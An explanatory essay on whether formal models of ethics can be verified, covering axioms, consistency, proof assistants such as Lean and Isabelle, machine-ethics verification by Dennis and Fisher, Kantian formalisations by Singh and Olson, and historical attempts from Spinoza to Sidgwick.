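# Can a Formal Model of Ethics Be Verified, and What Would It Mean to Solve Ethics?

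## Ethical theories, formal models and proofs

A formal model of ethics is a moral theory stated as axioms, an objective function or a program, precisely enough that others can prove or compute what follows from it. Attempts go back at least to the seventeenth century, when Baruch Spinoza laid out his *Ethics* in the style of a geometry textbook, with definitions, axioms and numbered propositions. Philosophers and computer scientists now do some of this work in proof assistants, programs that check every step of a formal proof. The theories come from moral philosophy and the standards of proof from logic. Most of the difficulty comes from combining the two, because an error-free proof can rest on a false moral premise.

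### A model with two axioms

A doctor has a limited supply of a medicine and three patients, Ana, Ben and Chloe. She can divide the supply equally, or she can concentrate it on Ana, who responds to it best. No other act is available. To decide which act is right she adopts two axioms, an axiom being a statement that a formal system assumes without proof:

- Maximising: an act is right if and only if no available act produces more total welfare.
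- Adding: welfare is a number that adds up across people.

She also needs some facts, and these are the welfare numbers she has:

| Act | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total | Worst-off patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Concentrate | 10 | 3 | 1 | 14 | 1 |

The verdict takes three steps to derive. Adding implies that dividing produces 12 and concentrating produces 14. Maximising then implies that dividing is not right, because concentrating produces more. It also implies that concentrating is right, because no available act produces more than 14. Logicians call a statement with a derivation like this a theorem. Anyone who accepts the axioms and the table has to accept the verdict.

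Maximising is plainly a moral claim. Adding is less obviously one, but it makes the large assumption that a unit of Ana's welfare is the same size as a unit of Ben's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* explains that one can find out which of two things a person prefers by asking what she would choose, but no such test shows whether her preference is stronger than somebody else's. If the doctor halves all of Ana's numbers, Ana's own ranking of the two acts stays the same, at 5 against 2 instead of 10 against 4. But the totals become 10 for dividing and 9 for concentrating, so the verdict changes from concentrating to dividing.

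### Valid arguments and sound ones

Now let the doctor drop Maximising and put another axiom in its place:

- Worst-off: an act is right if and only if no available act leaves the worst-off person with more welfare.

Dividing leaves the worst-off patient with 4 and concentrating leaves her with 1, so only dividing is right. This reverses the earlier verdict, although the table is the same.

The old proof and the new one are both valid, which means that each conclusion must be true if its premises are. An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are also true. The two conclusions contradict each other, so at most one of the arguments is sound. If the table is accurate, at least one of the two axioms is false, but neither derivation shows the doctor which one to give up.

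### Interpretations and consistency

So far "act", "right" and "welfare" have had their everyday meanings. The symbols of a formal system have no meaning until someone supplies an interpretation, which specifies what objects there are, what each name refers to and what each predicate is true of. Logicians call an interpretation that makes a set of axioms true a "model" of those axioms, but a formal model of ethics is a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* distinguishes the two uses. "Interpretation" is the safer word for the structure in which axioms hold.

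The doctor's case is one interpretation of Maximising and Adding, and a row of suitcases is another. Both axioms are true of the suitcases if "act" means "suitcase", "person" means "item inside", "welfare" means "weight in kilograms" and "right" means "at least as heavy as every other suitcase in the row". The geometer Moritz Pasch insisted in 1882 that nobody can learn from the axioms of geometry what "point" and "line" mean, only how the concepts are related. The same is true of "right" in a formal system of ethics. The person who builds the system has to specify, from outside it, that the word stands for moral rightness.

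Interpretations are also the standard way to show that axioms are consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from them. No contradiction is true in any interpretation, so it is enough to find one interpretation in which all the axioms hold. The doctor's table provides one for her axioms. Suppose she adds a third axiom to Maximising and Adding, that an act is never right if it leaves any patient below 2. Given the table, concentrating is now both right (by Maximising) and not right (by the new axiom, since Chloe gets 1). The three axioms are still consistent by themselves, because they all hold in any case where nobody falls below 2. The contradiction follows only when they are combined with the figures in the table. A consistency proof for a moral theory therefore does not show that the theory is free of contradiction in the cases people care about, unless the proof covers those cases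 too.

An interpretation can also show that a conclusion does not follow from the axioms. If we change the table so that dividing gives each patient 5, the axioms still hold, but dividing now wins by 15 to 14 and "concentrating is right" is false. That verdict therefore does not follow from the axioms alone. Nineteenth-century geometers used this method to show that Euclid's parallel postulate does not follow from his other axioms, and *Bennett's Conjecture in Lean 4* (2026) applies it to propositions from Spinoza's *Ethics*. In first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some", a conclusion has either a proof from the axioms or a counterexample of this kind.

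A formal counterexample does not always show that the original argument is invalid, since the translation may have left something out. "There is a son, so there is a father" fails if "son" and "father" are formalised as two unrelated predicates. The logicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann pointed out that a proof needs an analysis of what the two words mean. Similarly, someone who formalises "she promised, so she ought to do it" and finds that the conclusion does not follow must work out whether a moral premise is missing or the translation has left out part of what "promise" means.

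### The good and the right

The numbers in the doctor's table have to come from a theory of the good, which specifies which states of affairs are good and bad in themselves. Hurka (2014), in *Value Theory*, separates this from the theory of the right, which specifies which actions are right and wrong. If someone suffers pain in an accident that nobody could have foreseen, that is bad, though nobody acted wrongly. Maximising belongs to the theory of the right, and it can't determine which actions are right until a theory of the good specifies what welfare is. Hurka notes that most people who reject Maximising also need a theory of the good, since they usually recognise some duty to do good.

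Philosophers have proposed several theories of what is good. Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain bad. Desire theorists hold that what is good for a person is getting what she wants, or what she would want if she were fully informed. Perfectionists value human excellences such as knowledge and achievement, whether or not anyone desires them.

The choice of a theory of well-being can change what the doctor should do. Suppose the large dose would end Ana's pain but cloud her mind, and she would rather think clearly, as Sigmund Freud did when he refused painkillers at the end of his life. A hedonist would still assign her 10, but a desire theorist might assign her 7. The total for concentrating the drug would then drop to 11, below the 12 for dividing it, so dividing would become the right act even though Maximising and Adding are unchanged. A perfectionist might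 lower the number even for a patient who was happy to have her mind clouded.

### Three families of moral theory

Philosophers usually sort theories of how to act and live into three families. Consequentialists hold that only consequences determine whether an act is right. Deontologists hold that an act is right when it conforms to a moral norm, and that some acts are wrong however good their consequences. Virtue ethicists start from character traits such as honesty and benevolence, and explain the rest of ethics in terms of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) contrasts the three using a case where they agree that one should obviously help someone in need. A utilitarian (a consequentialist who measures outcomes by well-being) points out that helping maximises well-being, a deontologist that it follows the golden rule of treating others as one would want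 to be treated, and a virtue ethicist that it is charitable.

They conflict in the case called Transplant, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) uses to illustrate the contrast. Five of a surgeon's patients will die unless they get new organs, and a sixth, who is healthy, could supply them all. If the choice has no other effects, Maximising requires the surgeon to kill the healthy patient, while a deontologist forbids it.

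To represent this disagreement, a formal model needs a richer language, not just different numbers. The doctor's table records only outcomes, but a deontologist also needs to express *how* an outcome came about, for example by killing or by failing to save. Counting each killing as a very bad outcome does not capture the prohibition, because it implies that the surgeon ought to kill one innocent person whenever that prevents two other killings, which most deontologists deny. A virtue ethicist also needs terms for motives and dispositions, because a person who deals honestly only for fear of exposure is not an honest person.

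Theories within the same family can also disagree. Maximising descends from the classic utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, which the encyclopedia's entry on consequentialism breaks into eleven claims. Most pairs of these claims are logically independent, so a theorist can keep one and drop the other without contradiction. If the doctor maximises average welfare instead of total welfare, concentrating still wins, because the same three patients exist either way. But the result may change if she stops giving everyone's gains equal weight. For example, if she adds up the square roots of the welfare numbers, so that a gain counts for more when it goes to someone badly off, dividing scores 6 and concentrating scores about 5.89.

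### Normative ethics and metaethics

The questions the doctor has argued about so far all belong to normative ethics, the study of what is right, what is good and how to live. Metaethics studies what moral claims mean, what if anything makes them true, and how anyone could know them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* observes that positions on one level do not settle positions on the other. Two doctors can both accept Maximising while one believes it is true regardless of what anyone thinks and the other believes it is a human convention. Two others can disagree about whether Maximising or Worst-off is correct but agree that there is a fact of the matter.

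Metaethics affects whether a moral argument can be sound, because a sound argument must have true premises. Non-cognitivists hold that a person who calls an act wrong is expressing an attitude or telling others not to do it, rather than stating a belief that could be true or false. If they are right, it is unclear what it would mean for the doctor's argument to be sound, although she could still use the formal system to find out what her attitudes commit her to.

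### What a proof assistant checks

The doctor could type her argument into a proof assistant such as Lean or Isabelle. In Lean, a small core program called the kernel checks the proof and accepts or rejects it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem statement means. The kernel checks only validity, so human readers have to judge the meaning themselves.

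Lean also has a command that lists every axiom a proof relies on. Three belong to Lean's own logic and are harmless. If the list contains an axiom that the user has declared, the theorem holds only relative to that axiom. If the doctor declares Maximising as an axiom, the command lists it. If she makes it a hypothesis instead, it becomes part of the theorem, which now reads "if Maximising and Adding hold, and the numbers are these, then concentrating is right". The program displays its double blue check mark in both cases, and it would display the same mark beside the proof from Worst-off.

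A recent proof in mathematics is a useful comparison. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), using four criteria: the formal statement is the right one, the code compiles, the code proves that exact statement, and the proof is valid. Programs did nearly all of the checking for the last three. For the first, the communities relied on experts in Lean and number theory who had vetted the statement. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) found that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms.

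The doctor's theorem would depend on Maximising as well as those three, and moral philosophers disagree about Maximising. By comparison, a user has to take little on trust about the machine. In *What the Proofs Assume*, the developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with proofs in Isabelle, list two such assumptions, that the axioms of the underlying logic are consistent and that the prover has checked the proof correctly. They consider both very safe.

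People have already done this with far richer theories than the doctor's. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) adds about 100 lines of Isabelle code to an existing logic of obligation and derives a prohibition on lying. The derivation relies on a definition of lying and an assumption about the convention of trust, so a reader who doubts the result can check both. When researchers encoded the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument for a supreme moral principle, automated provers helped them find hidden problems in it, according to *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019). Outside ethics, *A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) uses Lean to show that a set of axioms about human action is consistent, by constructing a miniature Robinson Crusoe world in which they hold. The reader still has to check that the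 code transcribes the axioms correctly.

Machine checking is clearly useful even where nobody agrees on the axioms. How much can we learn about right and wrong by checking a formal model, given that "verified" can mean several things? And what would have to be achieved before we could reasonably call ethics solved?

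## What it means to verify a formal model of ethics

Someone who reports having verified a formal model of ethics could be making any of five claims, and each claim has its own test.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The axioms are consistent | Find an interpretation in which all of them hold |
| The conclusions follow | Give a proof that a checker accepts |
| The program implements the model | Prove this about the code, or search all of its possible runs |
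| The model is faithful to the theory it formalises | Have people who know the theory compare it with the formulas |
| The model is normatively correct | None that moral philosophers agree on |

A model can pass each of these tests and still fail the next one down.

### From consistency to correctness

A set of rules can be consistent in one logic and inconsistent in another. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) presents LogiKEy, a framework for experimenting with the choice of logic. The user picks a deontic logic (a logic of obligation, permission and prohibition), writes a moral or legal theory in it, and applies the theory to cases. At each stage, theorem provers search for proofs and model finders search for interpretations.

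One of their examples comes from European data protection law. A company must process personal data lawfully, and it must erase any data it has processed unlawfully. An agreement with the customer adds that the company must keep data that it processes lawfully. Suppose the company has processed Peter's data unlawfully. It ought to erase them, but in standard deontic logic it also ought to keep them, because it ought to process them lawfully and ought to keep whatever it processes lawfully. The axioms are therefore contradictory. The prover also derived an obligation to kill Mary, although the example contains nothing about her except her name, because contradictory axioms imply every statement.

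Benzmüller and colleagues then wrote the same rules in a logic that ties each obligation to particular circumstances. This time the model finder produced an interpretation in which all the rules hold, so they are consistent. It also found a counterexample showing that the rules do not imply that someone ought to kill Mary.

A program can also contradict a conclusion that follows from the model. Suppose the doctor with the three patients correctly proves from Maximising that concentrating the medicine is right, then writes a program that reads only the first digit of each welfare number. The program reads Ana's 10 as a 1, computes a total of 5 for concentrating, and recommends dividing.

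A program can implement its ethical model perfectly and still go wrong. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a smart home that was meant to get people out of the house if there was a fire at night. The program applied the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology which holds, among other things, that a bad effect may not be the means to a good one. The developers gave "the lights are on" a value of −1, because lights use electricity, and "people are safe" a value of 10. At night, people needed the lights on to see their way out. Having the lights on was therefore a bad effect that was the means to a good one, so the program ruled out the evacuation.

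Nobody who defends double effect wants to forbid turning on a light in a burning house, so the model was not faithful to the doctrine. But it is not obvious which part of the model to change, and the developers could not agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a side effect of the lights, which would remove it from the chain of causes that leads to the rescue.

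Finally, a model can be faithful to a bad theory. Dennis and Fisher also describe a robot that ranks its options by the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's fiction, which require it to protect humans, obey them and protect itself, in that order. They used the laws only as an ethical code for testing and consider the laws' shortcomings obvious. For example, the laws require a robot to kill a neighbour's dog if someone orders it to, since this injures no human. A faithful formalisation of the laws would require this too.

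### Why software needs a specification

In software engineering, verifying a program means showing that it meets its specification, which describes what the program has to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* distinguishes a specification from an ordinary description, which needs fixing if it does not match the system it describes. A specification has what the philosopher Raymond Turner calls "correctness jurisdiction" over the program, meaning that if the two do not match, the program needs fixing.

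Specifications can be wrong too, and comparing them with what the clients intended shows whether they are. If the clients want an app that blocks calls from call centres, and the specification describes a blacklist that nobody updates, a program can meet the specification and still let the calls through. The clients will notice, and they have the authority to say that this is not what they wanted.

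A specification also depends on a model of the world, which may be incomplete. On October 5, 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. Its radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon, which the designers had not foreseen. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, uses the incident to argue that the phrase "proven correct" is misleading, because a proof relates a program to a model of the world, and there is no comparable theory of how the model relates to the world itself. Smith also asks whose intentions count. The people may want peace, while the president thinks that peace requires a strong defence and the technician is told to write a program that responds to a change of voltage.

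This question is much harder to answer in ethics. Suppose slaveholders commission a program to give moral advice, and its advice matches their values exactly, as they intended. Most people would still say the advice is wrong, even if every slaveholder had approved it. Checking a moral theory the way engineers check a program would require a specification of what is right, and that specification would itself be a moral theory. Anyone who doubted it would need another moral theory to check it against.

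Software may not be so different from ethics. Abramson and Pike (2011) argue in *When Formal Systems Kill* that the idea of "right" requirements may be incoherent, because requirements change with users' needs and expectations. Some philosophers would say the same about morality. But then "normatively correct" would mean something like "what these people want at the moment", and a moral realist would reply that people can want the wrong things.

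### What Dennis and Fisher check instead

Dennis and Fisher would ideally like to prove that a system always chooses the most ethically correct action. They say this is difficult and perhaps impossible to formalise, because some cases have no agreed answer. In the best-known trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. People disagree about what to do, and small changes in how the problem is presented change their answers. If nobody can specify the correct output for an input, a prover has nothing to check the program's output against.

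They find two kinds of property they can formalise. One is that the program applies its ethical theory correctly. For the Asimov robot, they used a model checker, a program that explores every possible run of a system. It went through every way the laws could rank two or three available tasks. Whenever the robot chose a task that violated the law of self-protection, every alternative violated one of the two higher-priority laws.

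The other kind concerns scenarios in which the designers are confident of the right answer. In one, an uncrewed aircraft has to make an emergency landing, and the available sites may include an empty field, an empty public road, a field with power lines and a field with people in it. The model checker tried every combination of sites and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on the road only if there is no empty field.

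Checking a program's answers against a set of scenarios comes closer to testing normative correctness, but the designers decide which answers count as correct. If they are wrong about a scenario, a program that gives the same wrong answer will pass. The scenarios also have to be ones people already agree on, so passing them is weak evidence that the program is right about disputed cases, where people most want a theory.

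Some developers hope to avoid the problem by having the people affected review and approve the system's values. Dennis and Fisher do not think this is enough, and they point to the smart home as an example. Its rules looked straightforward, and many people would probably have approved them without noticing that they ruled out evacuating at night.

### Three readings of Kant's test

Under Immanuel Kant's Formula of Universal Law, you should act only on a maxim that you can at the same time will to be a universal law. A maxim is the principle on which someone acts, such as "I will make a false promise to get money". To apply the test, you imagine a world in which everyone acts on your maxim, and you reject the maxim if this leads to a contradiction. The formula appeals to people who build formal models because it does not mention any particular acts, so they can hope to derive the prohibitions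 on lying and murder instead of adding them by hand.

Two recent projects try to do this. *Automated Kantian Ethics*, by Lavanya Singh, adds the formula as an axiom to a deontic logic in Isabelle. In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) develops a new logic for the purpose, the Formula of the Universal Law Logic (FULL).

Both had to decide what Kant meant by a contradiction, which philosophers have debated for a long time. There are three main readings:

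- On the logical reading, you cannot even conceive of your act in the imagined world. If everyone made false promises, the practice of promising would not exist, so nobody could make a false promise.
- On the teleological reading, the universal law conflicts with purposes that rational agents have by nature. Murder is wrong because a world in which everyone murders conflicts with our natural purpose of happiness.
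- On the practical reading, which the philosophers Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard defend, your act would no longer achieve your purpose. If everyone in need of money made false promises, nobody would believe yours and you would not get the money.

Olson chooses the practical reading, and Singh does too, for similar reasons. The logical reading has trouble with murder, because killing doesn't depend on any convention, so people could still kill in a world where everyone did. Its defenders must add a second kind of contradiction to cover such cases. The teleological reading has to assume that people have natural purposes. The practical reading requires neither, and it can rule out murder for money, since in a world where everyone did this, somebody else would kill the murderer for the money.

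A proof checker could not have settled the choice between the logical and practical readings. One could write either reading as an axiom, and the checker would accept valid proofs from both, although murder for money passes the logical test and fails the practical one. The argument against the logical reading also depends on a moral judgment. Allowing murder counts as a defect only because everyone involved already believes that murder is wrong.

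### From a maxim to a prohibition

In Olson's main example, Karli wants money to travel and considers promising her friend Jan to repay a loan, with no intention of doing so. In FULL a maxim has two parts, an act and a purpose:

For(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli))

To turn this into a universal law, FULL replaces Karli with "every agent" and Jan with "some agent":

∀a (Wills(a, HasTravelMoney(a)) → ∃b Does(a, falsePromise(b)))

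In English, everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to somebody. The proof then assumes that Karli wills both her maxim and this law, and derives a contradiction:

1. Someone other than Karli wills to have travel money. This is a background premise. By the universal law, that person makes a false promise.
2. People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones. This is another background premise, and it implies that nobody believes such promises.
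3. A promise brings in money only if the other person believes it, which is the last background premise. So Karli's false promise will not get her the money.
4. By a rule of FULL, anyone who wills something also wills whatever follows from it. Karli therefore wills a world in which her false promise does not get her the money.
5. By another rule, acting on a maxim implies that the act causes the purpose. In willing her maxim, Karli therefore also wills that her false promise does get her the money.
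6. Nobody can will a statement and its negation. The assumption has led to a contradiction, so Karli's maxim is impermissible.

This proof is valid, but it does not need the universal law. Karli's own maxim already implies that she makes a false promise to Jan. By the premise in step 2, nobody then believes promises, and the rest of the proof follows as before. Kant thought that you find out what is wrong with your maxim by imagining that everyone acts on it, but here the conclusion follows even if only Karli acts on hers.

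The problem is the premise about belief, which implies that a single false promise anywhere destroys all trust in promises to repay. If somebody has made a false promise, then an honest promise will not bring in money either. So if Karli sincerely promises to repay Jan in order to get travel money, she runs into the same contradiction, and her maxim is also impermissible under the model.

Olson recognises that promising survives occasional breaches, and plans to add terms such as "most" and "few" to the logic to express this. A simpler repair would be to assume that people stop believing promises if *everyone* who wants money makes false ones, so that the proof would need the universal law again. A proof checker would accept the proof from either premise, since both are valid. Only someone who knows what the test is for could see that one of them does not serve that purpose.

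### The premises behind each verdict

Olson derives two more prohibitions. In one case, Karli plans to murder Jan, a rival candidate, to get and keep a job. In the other, she resolves never to help anyone so that she has more leisure. None of the background premises in the three cases contains the words "right" or "wrong", but no verdict follows without these premises.

| Maxim | Background premises |
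|---|---|
| Make a false promise to get travel money | Someone else wants travel money. A promise brings in money only if the other person believes it. People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones. |
| Murder a rival to get and keep a job | Murder achieves this only if nobody murders the murderer. Someone else wants to be hired over Karli. |
| Never help anyone, to have leisure | Everyone wants leisure. Nobody can live without some help from others. Only the living can will anything. |

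The universal law does produce a contradiction in the murder case. Karli's rival also acts on the maxim and murders her, so she does not keep the job. But if nobody wanted to be hired over Karli, the contradiction would disappear and the murder would count as permissible. Olson responds that Karli can never be certain that she has no rivals. That may be true, but it is odd for the wrongness of murder to depend on her uncertainty.

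The verdict also depends on how someone describes the act. Replacing "Karli murders Jan" with the equally true "Karli destroys a collection of cells" may allow the maxim to pass. Olson concedes that choosing the right description probably still takes moral judgment.

Singh has a related problem, because maxims in the Isabelle version consist of circumstances, an act and a goal. People can tailor the circumstances until a maxim passes. For example, a man called John Doe could resolve to lie for easy money whenever his name is John Doe. Singh notes that this maxim passes the test although it ought to fail. Few people have that name, so lies would remain rare even if everyone acted on it. Olson leaves circumstances out for this reason.

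### A prohibition that is too easy to prove

Using Isabelle, Singh also discovered that Kant's formula is inconsistent if it applies to maxims such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast", a problem that the literature on Kant had not discussed. Singh fixed this by restricting the axiom to "well-formed" maxims, in which the circumstances do not already contain the act or the goal.

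The formal definition of a well-formed maxim requires that in every possible world the circumstances hold, the agent does not perform the act, and the goal is not achieved. It should require only that the circumstances *can* hold without the act or the goal. Nobody ever acts on a maxim that meets the formal definition, so any statement beginning "if everyone acts on this maxim" is trivially true, including the statement that the maxim would fail to achieve its goal. Every well-formed maxim therefore fails Kant's test.

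Singh's proof that lying is wrong has five assumptions, including a definition of lying and a convention of trust, which holds that if everyone utters the same falsehood, nobody will believe it. Singh describes the proof as relying on both, but its steps cite only the other three assumptions, which give the form of the maxim and have nothing to do with lying. The same steps would also prove that joking is prohibited, though Singh proves it permissible. If no act can be both permissible and prohibited, then the assumptions about jokes contradict each other, and any statement can be proved from them.

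Singh tested whether the model is faithful to Kant, using eight properties that a Kantian theory should have. The new version passes all eight tests, the underlying deontic logic passes none, and an earlier formalisation by the philosopher Moshe Kroy passes two. However, two of the tests check whether the model *can* prohibit acts that depend on a convention, like promising, and natural acts, like killing. A model that prohibits every well-formed maxim would pass both. It would be useful to add a test that the model does not prohibit a harmless maxim, such as going for a walk to get some air.

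### What physicists can test

Physicists also rely on arguments that they cannot turn into rigorous proofs. For example, the Seiberg-Witten solution describes exactly how a certain quantum theory behaves at low energies, but it cannot yet be proved because nobody has constructed the theory in full mathematical detail. In *Axioms for physical reasoning*, Douglas (2026) therefore states the physical assumptions as eight named postulates and uses Lean to check what follows from them and some standard mathematics. Readers who trust Lean can then concentrate on the postulates. Douglas suggests that the method could work in many other disciplines. It would suit ethics well, because anyone who rejects a conclusion could identify which postulate they reject.

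Douglas also ran into the problem of empty assumptions. The early versions of several postulates were true whatever the physics was like. Lean still accepted the proofs, because a hypothesis that excludes nothing does not make a proof invalid. Douglas now checks whether each assumption could be satisfied trivially. The same check would be useful in formal ethics, where it would probably have flagged the definition of a well-formed maxim.

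So far physics and ethics are in the same position, but physicists can also test the postulates themselves. Douglas uses separate software to check statements with numerical content, in 278 checks at a precision of 30 to 40 digits. One set of proposed axioms passed 62 numerical checks, but a review of the exact wording still found three gaps. Physicists also trust the solution because three independent ways of calculating its central quantity agree. Physics as a whole also has to account for the results of experiments.

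Independent checks are hard to find in ethics. The doctor can calculate total welfare twice with different software, but this only checks her arithmetic, since both programs are based on the assumption that total welfare is what matters. Independent methods do sometimes agree, as the three families of moral theory do about helping someone in need. But they disagree about the surgeon in Transplant, which is the kind of case where a test would be most useful.

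The closest thing to an experiment in ethics is probably a considered judgment about a particular case, such as that the surgeon must not kill the healthy patient. A physicist who doubts a measurement can repeat it with an instrument that works on a different principle. Someone who doubts a moral judgment can ask other people or think about similar cases, but she will only get more moral judgments.

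## Attempts to put ethics on axioms, from Spinoza to Mally

Anyone who derives ethics from axioms has to give readers some reason to accept the axioms. Spinoza and John Locke both appealed to definitions, though in different ways. Francis Hutcheson relied on what people naturally approve of, and Henry Sidgwick set four tests that an axiom had to pass. Ernst Mally, who published the first formal deontic logic in 1926, relied mostly on his axioms sounding right. In 1939 the mathematician Karl Menger proved from Mally's axioms that whatever happens ought to happen.

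### Spinoza's proof that a free person never deceives

Part IV of Spinoza's *Ethics* (1677) has eight definitions, one axiom and 73 propositions. The axiom is that for every thing in nature, there is something stronger that can destroy it. Although this is not a moral claim, by proposition 72 Spinoza concludes that a free man always acts honestly and never deceives.

A "free man" here is someone whom reason alone guides. The proof supposes that such a man does deceive somebody. In the version on Early Modern Texts, it runs roughly as follows:

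1. A free man does everything on the advice of reason, so reason advises him to deceive.
2. Deceiving is therefore a virtue, and everyone would be better advised to deceive in order to stay alive.
3. It follows that people would be better advised to agree only in words and oppose each other in fact.
4. That is absurd, so a free man never deceives.

Step 2 uses proposition 24, which equates virtue with preserving oneself under the guidance of reason. Spinoza derives it from definition 8, where "virtue" is another word for power, and from a corollary that the effort to preserve oneself is the only foundation of virtue. He gets the corollary from Part III, where he argues that each thing's effort to go on existing is its essence, because only something outside a thing can destroy it. He thought it self-evident that only something outside a thing can destroy it. Step 4 uses a corollary to proposition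 31, that things are more useful to us the more they agree with our nature. That corollary relies on definition 1, where "good" means what we certainly know to be useful to us.

One can object to the starting points. A lit candle left alone burns up, so it at least appears to destroy itself. Someone can also agree that a thing is useful to us and still ask whether it is good, a kind of question that G. E. Moore later made famous.

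But the proof has a problem even if we accept all of the definitions. Spinoza considers a man who could escape death by treachery, and argues that if reason advised this man to be treacherous, it would advise everyone to deceive whenever they make agreements. This does not follow, because the advice could be limited to cases where people would otherwise be killed, and people who took it would still keep nearly all their agreements. Olson's proof about false promises had a similar gap, because one of its premises implied that a single false promise destroys all trust.

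Step 4 also has a gap. The Latin verb *convenire* can mean either to make an agreement or to agree in nature, but the corollary concerns only agreement in nature. Spinoza argues in proposition 35 that people who live by reason always agree in nature. However, people who threaten to kill a free man are usually not living by reason.

It is also unclear whom the theorem is about. Spinoza holds that human beings are always subject to passions, so nobody is guided by reason alone, and "a free man never deceives" is true only because there are no free men. His preface suggests treating the free man as a model we want to resemble. But then the theorem is a reason to be honest only for people who want to resemble the free man.

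Anyone who translates or formalises proposition 72 has to decide what it prohibits, because Spinoza's phrase *dolo malo* could mean deceit or, more broadly, bad faith. Mahon (2013), in *Spinoza, Bad Faith, and Lying*, considers a witness who says something untrue in court because the murder suspect would otherwise kill him. The statement might save his life even if nobody believes it, so he is insincere but doesn't need to deceive anyone. Mahon thinks that Spinoza probably meant deceit, but that the text does not settle it.

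### Locke and the dictionary objection

Locke thought that morality could be demonstrated like mathematics. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), he argued that we can't fully know what gold is, because our idea of gold is an imperfect copy of something in nature. But the mind makes the idea of a triangle itself rather than copying it from nature, so a figure that doesn't match the idea is not a triangle. Locke believed that the mind also makes ideas like justice and theft, so we can know them completely and work out how they are related.

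Locke's best-known example is "where there is no property there is no injustice". He defines property as a right to something, and injustice as the violation of such a right. If nobody has a right to anything, there is no right to violate and so no injustice. Locke considered this as certain as anything in Euclid.

George Berkeley wrote in his notebooks that to demonstrate morality in this way, one need only make a dictionary and see which words include which. David Hume later called Locke's proposition an imperfect definition. Neither thought it was false. Its weakness is that people who disagree about justice can all accept it. Suppose one man legally owns another, and a neighbour helps the slave escape. A slaveholder will say the neighbour violated a property right. An abolitionist will say there was no such right, and that the owner was violating the slave's right to his own body. Locke's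 definitions are compatible with both views because they do not specify who has a right to what.

Euclid's geometry rests on postulates as well as definitions, for example that one can draw a straight line between any two points, so Locke can't cite it to show that definitions alone yield nontrivial theorems. Locke did have something like postulates in mind, because he thought that our duties follow from the idea of a wise and powerful God who made us and the idea of ourselves as rational creatures. That would be a substantial theory, though an atheist would reject the first premise, and some believers would ask why being made by someone creates a duty to obey him.

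Locke never wrote the demonstration. When his friend William Molyneux pressed him for it, he answered in 1696 that the Gospel already contains so perfect a body of ethics that people need not work one out by reason.

### Hutcheson's algebra of virtue

Hutcheson believed that people have a moral sense, which makes them approve of benevolence when they see it. The first edition of his *Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue* (1725) advertised on its title page an attempt to introduce mathematical calculation into morality. The calculation starts from several "propositions, or axioms", of which the main one is:

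M = B × A

M is the amount of public good that a person produces, B is her benevolence and A is her ability. Dividing by A gives B = M/A, so of two people who do the same amount of good, the less able one is more virtuous. For example, a rich woman who does 50 of the 100 units of good she could do has a benevolence of 0.5, while a poor man who does 8 of the 10 units he could do has a benevolence of 0.8.

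Hutcheson also corrected for self-interest. If the rich woman did 20 of her 50 units of good for her own profit, those 20 do not count, and her benevolence falls to 0.3. Someone who does all the good in her power scores 1, the maximum, and Hutcheson inferred that a weak creature could equal the gods in virtue.

The examples measure a person's ability by the most good she could do. B is then the share of that good she actually does, so M = B × A is true by definition, whatever she feels. A miser who funds half a hospital because of a clerical error would count as fairly benevolent. To exclude him, Hutcheson would need to measure benevolence independently of its results. But then the equation would be a hypothesis about how feelings relate to results, and there is no obvious reason to expect an exact product. Thomas Reid objected more generally in *An Essay on Quantity* (1748) that nobody can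 calculate with virtue until somebody finds a way to measure it.

By then Hutcheson had dropped the algebra from the fourth edition, published in 1738, explaining that on second thoughts it seemed useless and that some readers disliked it. The rest of the theory, including the principle that the best action produces the greatest happiness for the greatest numbers, hardly changed, which suggests that the formulas had contributed little. Economists later did more to justify their formulas. John Harsanyi, for example, derived a weighted sum of utilities from axioms about rational choice.

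### Sidgwick's four tests

Sidgwick agreed that ethics needs self-evident axioms, but he knew that people easily mistake a habit or a strong feeling for self-evidence. In *The Methods of Ethics*, which first appeared in 1874, he set out four conditions that a proposition must meet:

- Its terms are clear and precise.
- It still seems self-evident after careful reflection.
- It is consistent with the other propositions that one accepts as self-evident.
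- Other competent judges do not deny it. If someone does, and I have no more reason to suspect a mistake in her mind than in my own, I should suspend judgment.

He then applied them to the rules of everyday morality, and most of the rules failed. "Keep your promises" seems self-evident until one asks whether it covers a promise obtained by fraud, a promise to someone who has since died, or a promise that would now harm its recipient if kept. The rule isn't precise if it leaves these cases open, and competent people disagree about how to settle them.

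Sidgwick also warned against sham axioms, which pass the tests because they have no content, and so face the dictionary objection. For example, nobody denies that we should give people what is due to them, because "what is due to them" just means what we should give them.

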